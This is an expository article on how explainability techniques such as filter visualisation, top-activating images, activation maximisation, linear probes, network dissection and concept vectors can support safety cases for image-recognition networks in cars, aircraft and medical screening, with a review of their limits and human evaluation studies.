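# Explainability techniques for the safety assurance of neural networks: visualisation, inspection and input masking

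## What safety assurance asks of a neural network

Explainability techniques help show how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Some produce pictures of what parts of the network respond to, and some analyse the patterns of numbers inside it. Others cover up part of an image and record how the output changes, or mark the influential pixels on a heat map. Safety assurance is the practice of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Explainability becomes relevant to safety assurance when engineers put a network into equipment that can hurt people, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians, an aircraft that finds the runway by camera or a system that screens X-rays for cancer. With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do and check the code against it. Much of that checking does not apply to a neural network, because it learns its behaviour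 from examples.

### From pixels to an output

A colour image reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel: red, green and blue. The network passes them through a series of layers, and each layer turns one grid of numbers into another. The computing elements of a layer are its units, or neurons. A unit takes some numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, its output is

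a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This output is the unit's activation for that image. Other rules than the cut-off at zero exist, but this one is very common.

Most of the image networks in the safety literature are convolutional. Each unit takes its inputs from one small patch of the previous grid, and units at different positions share a set of weights, called a filter. Applying a filter at every position maps where its pattern occurs in the image. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean, gives the sizes for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 by 3, and produces a 55 by 55 grid with 96 activations at every position, about 290,000 in all. Four more sets of filters follow, and the grid shrinks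 to 13 by 13 with 256 activations at each position. The last layers combine these into one score per category, and the network outputs the category with the highest score. The pattern of activations between the first layer and the last is the network's internal representation of the image.

Training sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the kind that safety guidance mostly deals with, people first label a large set of images with the right answers. The weights start at random values, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over the data many times. The same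 calculus gives the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel, which is the starting point for one family of heat maps.

A trained network can be defective even if a line-by-line review of its training program finds no bugs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry, distinguishes three such defects. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right function. The training images are only a sample of the world, so the function that fits them best may not be the one that fits the world best. The search through possible weights may stop at a poor solution.

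### Verification, validation and the safety case

Safety engineers validate and verify a component before it goes into service. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones, and verification checks that the product meets them. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning summarises these as the questions "Did we build the right item?" and "Did we build the item right?"

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) works through an example in which a car must stop for people at a crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and place them correctly. A network can't interpret that sentence, so engineers have to turn it into measurable quantities. In the example, the detector must find any person in the defined area with an accuracy of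 at least 0.93 and get positions right to within five pixels. The box it draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. It must do this across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. Validation checks whether a car whose detector met those figures would stop in time. To do this, experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate such a detector and observe what happens. Verification measures whether the trained network meets the requirements.

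The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The top-level claim might be that pedestrian detection is safe enough for city streets by day and night. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones about the requirements, the data, the trained network and its installation in the car. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of safety cases, describes this structure as a hierarchy in which the lowest claims rest on concrete evidence and support the ones above. Engineers usually draw it in a standard diagram notation. The process of Hawkins and colleagues yields 34 items of evidence, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied that process to a learnt component in an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

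More evidence does not always make a safety case stronger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without checking whether the items depend on each other or could fail from a common cause. This matters particularly for explanations. If a developer computes heat maps on the same images used to measure accuracy, neither the heat maps nor the accuracy figure will cover situations missing from those images.

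Regulators now rely on safety cases. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case. At the forum's March session, Japan's representative said the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its network is safe, and an assessor has to judge that argument.

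### What breaks when behaviour is learnt

The task given to a neural network is hard to specify completely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) notes that the phrase "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous. Engineers can settle some of these questions, but they cannot write down the correct output for every possible image, so the training data stand in for the missing specification. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to state as a requirement. They also observe that developers find the vagueness attractive because it spares them from specifying the task. The vagueness becomes a problem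 with rare events, such as accidents, where data are scarce and the safety engineer most needs a definite requirement.

In Burton's formulation, the ideal is that for every input i, if the assumptions A(i) about the operating conditions hold, then the guarantee G(i, M(i)) also holds, where M(i) is the system's output. Nobody can check this for every street scene, so the working requirement is that the probability of an input satisfying G, given that it satisfies A, reaches an agreed threshold. This probability can only be estimated, because it depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads, and no one knows that distribution exactly. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million independent trials without a failure, and successive frames of one video are far from independent.

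Safety assurance also requires traceability, a record that links each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) calls this the backbone evidence of a safety case. In ordinary software, an assessor can trace the requirement to stop for pedestrians to a function and read it, but in a neural network that requirement traces to millions of weights, none of which a reader could recognise as relating to pedestrians. Code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two techniques in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, do not carry over directly to neural networks. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) adds that when a task needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot refine its requirements into the low-level ones that a programmer would implement.

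Borg, Englund and Duran (2017), in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, suggested three places where the traceability link could end: a "safety cage", which is a conventional program that surrounds the network and intervenes when something looks wrong; the examples used for training and testing; or a version of the network that a person can interpret. Only the last option needs explainability techniques. The question is still open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists traceability from the operating conditions down to the network among the key remaining challenges. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, conceded that learnt behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component.

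Testing also has a weakness, because a network can pass by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no valid link to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learnt position and ignored shape. At least three rules would have passed the first test: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on any number of further pictures with the same arrangement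 could not have shown which rule the network was using.

The same can happen at the crossing if nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are walking on painted stripes. A detector that relies heavily on the stripes may reach the required 0.93 as easily as one that relies on the human figure, and the difference appears only when someone steps out where the paint has worn away. Mathematical guarantees do not remove this difficulty. *CoDANN II* describes bounds on how much worse a network can do on unseen data than on its training data. These bounds assume that both kinds of data come from the same distribution. They usually depend on the type of network and the amount of data, and they do not take into account which rule the network learned. If the stripes are as reliable a cue in the unseen images as in the training set, the detector that relies on them therefore gets the same guarantee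 as the one that relies on the human figure.

Tests can expose a shortcut if their data differ from the training set in the feature the shortcut relies on. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such tests, and pictures with randomised sizes would have ruled out pixel-counting. But somebody has to think of varying the size, or of photographing people on unmarked roads, and there are endless other things to vary. The best reason for a safety engineer to care about explanations is that they may suggest which test to run next.

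### What counts as an explanation

EASA's 2024 concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Interpretability often refers to how well a person can follow the workings of the model itself; a small decision tree is interpretable in this sense, unlike AlexNet. Transparency often means openness about a system's design, data and limits. Writers use these terms inconsistently. *CoDANN II* does not separate explainability from interpretability, because their definitions vary from author to author, and it uses transparency to mean how understandable an explanation is. NIST, the US standards agency, lists all three as distinct characteristics of a trustworthy system. A safety case that claims any of these properties needs to define it.

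Explanations also differ in scope, which matters more in practice because it affects which claims they can support. An item-level explanation concerns the trained network as a whole, for example a catalogue of the patterns to which its filters respond. An output-level explanation concerns a single result, for example a heat map of the pixels that led the detector to report a pedestrian in one frame. Other authors call these global and local explanations. A safety claim covers every condition in which the system has to work, its operational design domain, but a heat map is direct evidence about only one frame. Using a few hundred heat maps to support a claim about the network therefore requires a further argument about how the frames were chosen and why the rest should resemble them.

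In a sense, every network's architecture and weights already give a complete item-level explanation. *CoDANN II* points out that one could account for any output by going through the millions of computations and understand no more than before. A usable explanation has to leave most of them out, and what remains may be easy to read yet misrepresent the network. The value of any technique therefore depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the network computes. An assessor learns something about a detector from a heat map centred on a pedestrian's body only if the map is faithful.

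How much detail an explanation should include depends on who will use it. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators have specialist knowledge and can spend days studying an explanation to find faults and learn where the network stops performing well. A pilot or driver has only seconds to decide whether to accept an output. EASA therefore sets separate objectives for the two groups. An image of the pattern that most strongly activates a filter might help a developer decide what data to collect, but it would distract a pilot in flight.

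Explanations appeal to developers and assessors because they can provide information that an accuracy figure does not. An accuracy of 0.93 means seven errors in a hundred cases, but it does not show what those errors have in common. An explanation might indicate whether the detector depends on the person or on the stripes, and whether it would still report a pedestrian if the stripes were missing. It might reveal that nothing inside the network responds to wheelchairs. After a missed detection, it might help an investigator work out what in the scene caused the miss and where else the same thing could happen. Burton puts this type of evidence in a separate category, concerned with weaknesses inside the model, because measured failure rates will typically not be enough to show that a system meets its safety threshold. Explanations cannot replace failure rates either, since a detector that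 attends only to the human figure, as its designers hoped, can still miss one pedestrian in ten.

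## Visualising what filters and neurons respond to

An item-level explanation of an image network can start from its units. In this work, a "unit" of a convolutional network usually means one filter applied across the whole image, and its activation is the average over all positions. An assessor of the detector at the crossing might ask whether any unit responds to wheelchairs, and whether the units behind the "pedestrian" output respond to people or to painted stripes. To investigate, engineers can draw a filter's weights as a small image, collect the photographs that activate a unit most, or synthesise an image that activates it more than any photograph does.

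### Drawing the first-layer filters

A filter in the first layer has three weights for each pixel of its patch, one each for red, green and blue. Rescaling the weights to the brightness range of a screen turns the filter into a small colour picture, so AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters give 96 pictures of 11 by 11 pixels. Among patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the filter's weighted sum is largest for the patch that is proportional to the filter, so the picture closely resembles what the filter responds to most strongly. The pictures typically show edges at various angles, fine stripes and blobs of colour.

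*CoDANN II* shows 32 such filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, from a network that detects aircraft. It places them beside the same network's filters before training, when the weights were still random. An assessor can use this comparison as a basic check, because noisy filters in a supposedly finished network may mean that training stopped too early. The report warns against taking false confidence from clean filters, which do not show that training went well.

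The method stops being useful after the first layer. AlexNet's third set has 384 filters, each 3 by 3 by 256, and the 256 weights at each position apply to the outputs of the previous layer's filters, not to colours. Drawing the whole set would take more than 98,000 grey tiles of nine pixels each. To interpret a tile, a reader would first have to know what the corresponding filter in the previous layer responds to, and that filter depends in turn on the one before it. First-layer pictures don't show what later layers respond to, because two detectors could share the same edge and colour filters but combine them differently, so that one responds to human figures and the other to stripes.

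### Collecting the images that most activate a unit

For deeper layers, an engineer can run a large set of images through the network, record a unit's activation for each, and keep the few images with the highest activations, often nine. This works for any unit in any layer. For an output unit, these are the images on which the network is most confident. The assessor then looks for what the images have in common. If the top nine for a unit in the crossing detector all contain wheelchairs, the unit is probably related to wheelchairs in some way.

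A unit whose top nine photographs show wheelchairs may be responding to something that accompanies them, such as a ramp. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear together with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. If the collection contains no photographs of wheelchairs, none will appear among the top nine, however the unit would respond to one.

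The top images also leave out most of a unit's behaviour. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), checking a description of a unit only against its top images measures recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. This check does not show what activates the unit weakly, or whether everything that fits the description activates it. The paper instead uses the correlation between description and activation across all inputs. This matters for safety because a developer who claims that a unit detects wheelchairs needs it to respond to nearly all of them, and nine wheelchair images from a large collection are little evidence that it does.

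Where to cut off the list matters too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the practice of keeping every image whose activation s(x) exceeds a threshold m. Strong activations are rare, so many of the selected images lie only just above the threshold, and a small change in m can replace many of them and alter what the unit seems to respond to. Taking only the few highest has the opposite fault, because the same extreme examples keep coming back. Zhou and colleagues propose to weight images smoothly instead, in proportion to

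p(x) · exp(β·s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images and β sets how strongly to favour high activation. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they matched both rules for average activation and then shifted the target slightly. The smooth rule's selection changed by between about half and three-quarters as much as the threshold rule's.

Vision transformers, now common in image recognition, need a further adjustment. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and combine information from all the patches in each layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers often respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one, so a viewer looking at the whole image cannot tell what caused the activation. The paper's remedy is to show the patches that activate a feature most instead of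 whole images.

### Synthesising an image by activation maximisation

Activation maximisation, which researchers also call feature visualisation, dates from 2009. It searches for the image x* that scores highest on

g(x) − λR(x),

where g(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images (the regulariser) and λ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. The program runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, x ← x + η·∂(g − λR)/∂x. It repeats this until the image stops improving or reaches a set activation. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

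Without a penalty, the result tends to look like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. A simple penalty R is the size of the pixel values. Another is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses to smooth the image. Some programs also blur, shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Most experiments test a version published by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in 2017, which adjusts the image's component waves instead of its pixels. A 2023 method called MACO fixes the strength of each wave at the value typical of natural images and optimises only how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies MACO to both output and intermediate layers of vision transformers. *Representation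 Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) presents one procedure for both convolutional networks and transformers.

The penalty affects how to interpret the picture. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising g(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(g(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is the engineer's assumption about what images look like. If the synthesised picture has broad smooth areas, the unit may respond to smooth areas, or the total-variation penalty may have produced them.

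Generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, can replace the penalty. The program then searches only among images that the generator can make. The main drawback, according to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), is that nobody can tell how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises the text prompt for an image generator, Stable Diffusion, until the pictures activate the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that this method can find only what a prompt can express, whereas many units respond to patterns that have no name.

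Zhou and colleagues' own method uses no prompt and instead steers the generator towards higher activation at each step as it turns noise into a picture. They tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. Four people and two language models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. The raters saw only synthetic pictures, so the study does not show whether these convey an idea more clearly than ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues also concede that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns on which a model relies. This is a serious limitation for an assessor, because a shortcut may be such a pattern.

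Görgün and colleagues adjust a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, rather than maximising the activation. The references are either random pictures of a category or the patches that most activate an inner unit. For inner units, they also weight the activations by their relevance to the unit, which helps to keep out background that accompanies the object, such as grass behind an animal. They tested the method by generating category pictures from a large vision transformer and showing them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images to words. CLIP recognised the category in 68% of the new pictures, 4% of MACO's and 65% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a user study also rated the new pictures higher and described them more accurately.

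For the category "pineapple", the pictures linked the most relevant neurons to collections of fruit. Görgün and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs showed fruit in groups. An assessor could check this by testing the network on single pineapples. But the method builds its pictures to resemble reference photographs, so they will tend to share that collection's gaps. In this respect they are closer to the top-nine display than to a free search.

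*CoDANN II* treats synthetic images as sanity checks rather than explanations. A picture that maximises the "helicopter" output but shows some other object would point to a fault. Seeing the expected object guarantees nothing, though, because different settings can produce quite different pictures for the same unit. An assessor could also easily misread a picture. In one of the report's examples, the picture that maximised the "background" output for one box in the image still contained something like a small helicopter. This might have looked like a defect, but it arose because other boxes also influenced the optimisation.

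Synthetic images can also be very unlike anything the network processes in use. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the technique to a network that predicts brain activity. Their optimised images raised the predicted response of a face-selective region to about four times the level for a natural photograph of a face. However, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports that optimised images reveal structure in image-generating models that dataset examples do not. This has always been the argument for synthesis, since an unconstrained search should keep the features that drive a unit and drop those that merely occur alongside them. Experiments with people have tested that expectation.

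### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked participants to predict how units in GoogLeNet (Inception V1) would respond to images. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network from 2014, trained here on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

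In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. Participants were also faster and more confident with the natural images. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider (72% against 91%), and people who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people. When participants had only a single strongly activating image as reference, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones, which is a reason not to illustrate a unit with just one picture in a report. Participants did not do significantly better on units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable.

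The test images were natural, which could have given natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs, and an assessor of a car or an aircraft certainly needs that explanation. Another limit, which they acknowledge, is that the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range to make the task as easy as possible. The scores are therefore closer to an upper bound than to typical performance.

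Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether synthetic images help people identify what causes a unit to activate, in a 2021 study with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs. The synthetic images therefore gave no measurable advantage over the alternatives, although this task should have favoured them. Participants with no reference images were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible, which requires no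 knowledge of the unit, scored 63%.

Both studies used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first study's design to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. People did better with natural examples than with synthetic images in every network tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to make them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

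The most worrying result for safety came when the researchers made a small change to the task for two of the networks, replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Participants' accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, so the participants' understanding already failed on images that activate the unit far more strongly than the ordinary frames a detector processes for most of a journey.

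More recent work suggests that even the early scores were too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They apparently did this by elimination, because the weakly activating references still showed what the unit did not respond to. The 2023 study had put ResNet-50 ahead of this transformer, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when each score is measured from that network's own baseline.

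Colin and colleagues then removed the two-way choice. They studied patterns that a second network had extracted from the internal representations of six vision transformers, because single neurons often respond to several concepts. For each of these features, they showed people a synthetic image, nine natural examples and heat maps of where the feature appeared in them. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

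A transformer trained on labelled images had a clicking score of 86, where 50 is chance. Four foundation models of similar size, which are trained on very large collections for use in many tasks, scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2, one of these four, had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions, yet participants were most confident about its features. An assessor's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore poor evidence that they do. Features that appeared in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier to understand. Accuracy on standard vision tasks was not significantly linked to interpretability, though six models are too few to rule out a link.

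*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) supports the same conclusion for transformers. It measured how clearly a unit's top examples share a theme, and checked such measures against human judgements. Vision transformers usually scored lower, as did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. A manufacturer that replaces an older convolutional detector with a transformer may therefore learn less from these displays, even if the new detector is more accurate.

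### Whether synthetic images take the same path as natural ones

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reasoned that if a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this on the output units of Inception V1, each of which has a known category. In each layer, they ranked the units by activation and calculated the correlation between the rankings for two images. They scaled the correlations so that pairs of photographs averaged 1 if they were from the same category and 0 if they were from different categories.

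Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a synthetic cat as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But the mismatch continued into layers that earlier work associates with parts of objects. The network therefore produces a high "cat" score for the synthetic image largely through different processing, and the image may reveal little about how the network processes a real cat.

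The experiment covered only one method and one network, so newer methods need to be tested separately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the experiment on every new method. Passing would not prove a method reliable, particularly in the case of Görgün and colleagues' approach, which might do well partly because it is designed to make activations match those of real images.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what the image that maximises a unit's activation can reveal about the unit. They treat a unit as a function f from images to activations, and suppose that an observer knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and both values. The observer must then predict f(x) for a new image x. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a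 smaller error, because some other network always has the same two images but behaves differently elsewhere. The observer cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two units that each take two inputs between 0 and 1 show why. Let one unit compute 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the other 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their pictures are identical. Yet for the input (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The guarantee fails even for these simple functions, and the proof shows that it also fails for convex functions and for networks trained in the usual way. The guarantee holds only for still simpler cases, such as a straight-line function of a single input. If an engineer knows a tight limit on how fast the activation can change between similar images, the pictures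 can at least show whether an activation is nearer its maximum or minimum.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee but do not make the pictures useless, and Borowski's participants did predict units better than chance with them. However, a safety argument often needs the guarantee, and the theorem means that an assessor cannot infer a unit's general behaviour from its synthetic image without other knowledge about the network. A developer can also make such pictures misleading on purpose while the network performs as before, so an assessor should be wary of relying on pictures that a developer supplies.

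Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. In the crossing example, a synthetic image full of stripes for the "pedestrian" output would be a good reason to test the detector on people crossing unmarked roads, but an image of a human figure would not justify skipping that test.

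## Inspecting the internal representation

With pictures of what a unit responds to, the viewer has to name the pattern. An analyst can also choose a concept first, such as "wheelchair" or "painted stripes", collect images with and without it, and measure how the network's activations differ. Another assessor can reproduce this measurement, and it works for patterns spread over hundreds of units as well as for single units. The analyst needs a separate experiment to find out whether the output depends on the concept.

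### Testing whether a layer encodes a concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of one layer while the network itself stays fixed. Let h(x) be the list of activations that the image x produces in that layer. The analyst labels each image y = 1 if it contains a wheelchair and y = 0 if not, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

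is as close as possible to the labels. Here w·h(x) is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe then recognises wheelchairs in new images, the layer carries information about them in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Units in the next layer also work with weighted sums, so they could pick it out too.

Analysts keep the probe simple because a large one could learn to recognise wheelchairs from almost anything, including the raw pixels. Even a linear probe can mislead when the layer is wide. With 4,096 activations and 200 labelled images, it can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even shuffled ones, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. Analysts also need to compare that accuracy with a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

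Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests single units. It needs images in which people have outlined the concept pixel by pixel. The analyst stretches the unit's grid of activations to the size of each image and keeps the area M(x) where the activation exceeds a threshold T. The score compares this area with the outlined region L(x), adding up over all the images:

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

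IoU stands for "intersection over union", the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. In the original version, T is the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions, and the unit counts as a detector of the concept if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If the active area and the outlined area are the same size, a unit reaches 0.04 with less than 8% of its active area on the concept. However, a good unit can fail to pass the threshold if the concept is rare. If wheelchairs fill 0.02% of the pixels in the test images, even a unit that is active on all of those pixels cannot score above 0.04, because by the definition of T it is active on 0.5% of positions. An assessor therefore needs to know how common the concept is in the test images before interpreting a score.

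Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, bring in the network's output. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for images of the concept from those for random images. The vector v, of length 1, points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the concept. Let g be the function that the remaining layers compute, from this layer's activations to the "pedestrian" score. The sensitivity of that score to the concept in image x is

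S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the direction v. The published measure is the share of pedestrian images for which S(x) is positive. If v stands for painted stripes and the share is 0.9, slightly strengthening the stripes direction raises the "pedestrian" score in nine images out of ten. The analyst repeats the procedure with vectors trained on random sets of images, because a meaningless direction can also give a share well away from one half. The measure counts only signs, so a negligible influence present in every image scores higher than a strong influence present in half of them.

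### From finding a concept to showing that it matters

Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ for the human figure and h₂ for the stripes. One detector computes its "pedestrian" score as h₁ and another computes it as 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂. A probe for stripes works perfectly on both because it only has to read h₂. Yet the stripes have no effect on the first detector's score and dominate the second's, so an assessor cannot tell from the probe's accuracy which detector is in the car.

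If v points exactly along h₂, the sensitivity S would distinguish the two detectors, with a value of 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. But if most of the stripe photographs also show people, the classifier may learn a mixed direction such as (0.6, 0.8). The first detector would then have a sensitivity of 0.6 to "stripes", although its output does not depend on them. Adding photographs of empty crossings would help the classifier separate stripes from people.

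Inspection can also appear to reveal concepts that a network does not represent. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

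The most direct way to test whether the network uses a concept is to change the activations and run the rest of the network. To remove a concept direction v, which is called ablation, the analyst replaces h with h − (h·v)v. To strengthen it, the analyst replaces h with h + αv for a chosen α. In the crossing example, the analyst would ablate the stripes direction for a few thousand images and count how many pedestrians the detector now misses. The count needs a control, such as removing random directions that change the activations by as much.

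The change in accuracy after removing a direction from a detector's activations does not by itself prove whether the detector relies on the concept that direction represents. A detector may encode stripes in several places, so removing one direction may change little even if the detector relies on stripes. A large drop in accuracy may mean only that the altered activations are unlike any the later layers received in training. This is a particular risk when a unit is set to zero but its activation is normally far from zero, so many analysts set it to its average instead.

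Vision researchers increasingly accept that showing examples is not enough. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines an aircraft classifier, warns that a coherent set of top-activating images may not show whether a feature influences the model's behaviour. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) intervenes on a feature to describe it. The method feeds a blank white image to a vision model attached to a language model, strengthens one feature, and has the language model describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description can only come from the feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) objects that such methods rely on a language model, which a runway or pedestrian detector does not usually have.

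### Schwalbe's checks for driving perception

Safety requirements for driving often contain everyday concepts that the network never outputs. A detector may report "person" and "vehicle" but have no output for eyes or legs, so a requirement such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" cannot be checked against its outputs. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Schwalbe (2022) supplied the missing outputs with concept models, which are linear probes that mark where in the image a concept appears.

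Schwalbe adapted an existing method, Net2Vec, to large object detectors, high-resolution images and small concepts such as body parts. At each position in a layer's grid, the concept model takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a value between 0 and 1 for a concept such as "eye". A few labelled images are enough to train the model, and its weights serve as the network's representation of the concept. Schwalbe tested the adapted method on a standard dataset, an artificial one and two realistic ones related to driving.

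One group of checks concerns what the layer represents. The layer should encode concepts that matter to the task, such as eyes or facial features for a pedestrian detector. The encoding should not change with factors that ought to be irrelevant, such as a person's size. Concepts with similar meanings should also have similar weight vectors. A failed check would give the developer a specific fault to investigate, such as a detector that encodes legs in large figures but not in small ones. Passing shows that the information is available to later layers, subject to the same limits as any other probe.

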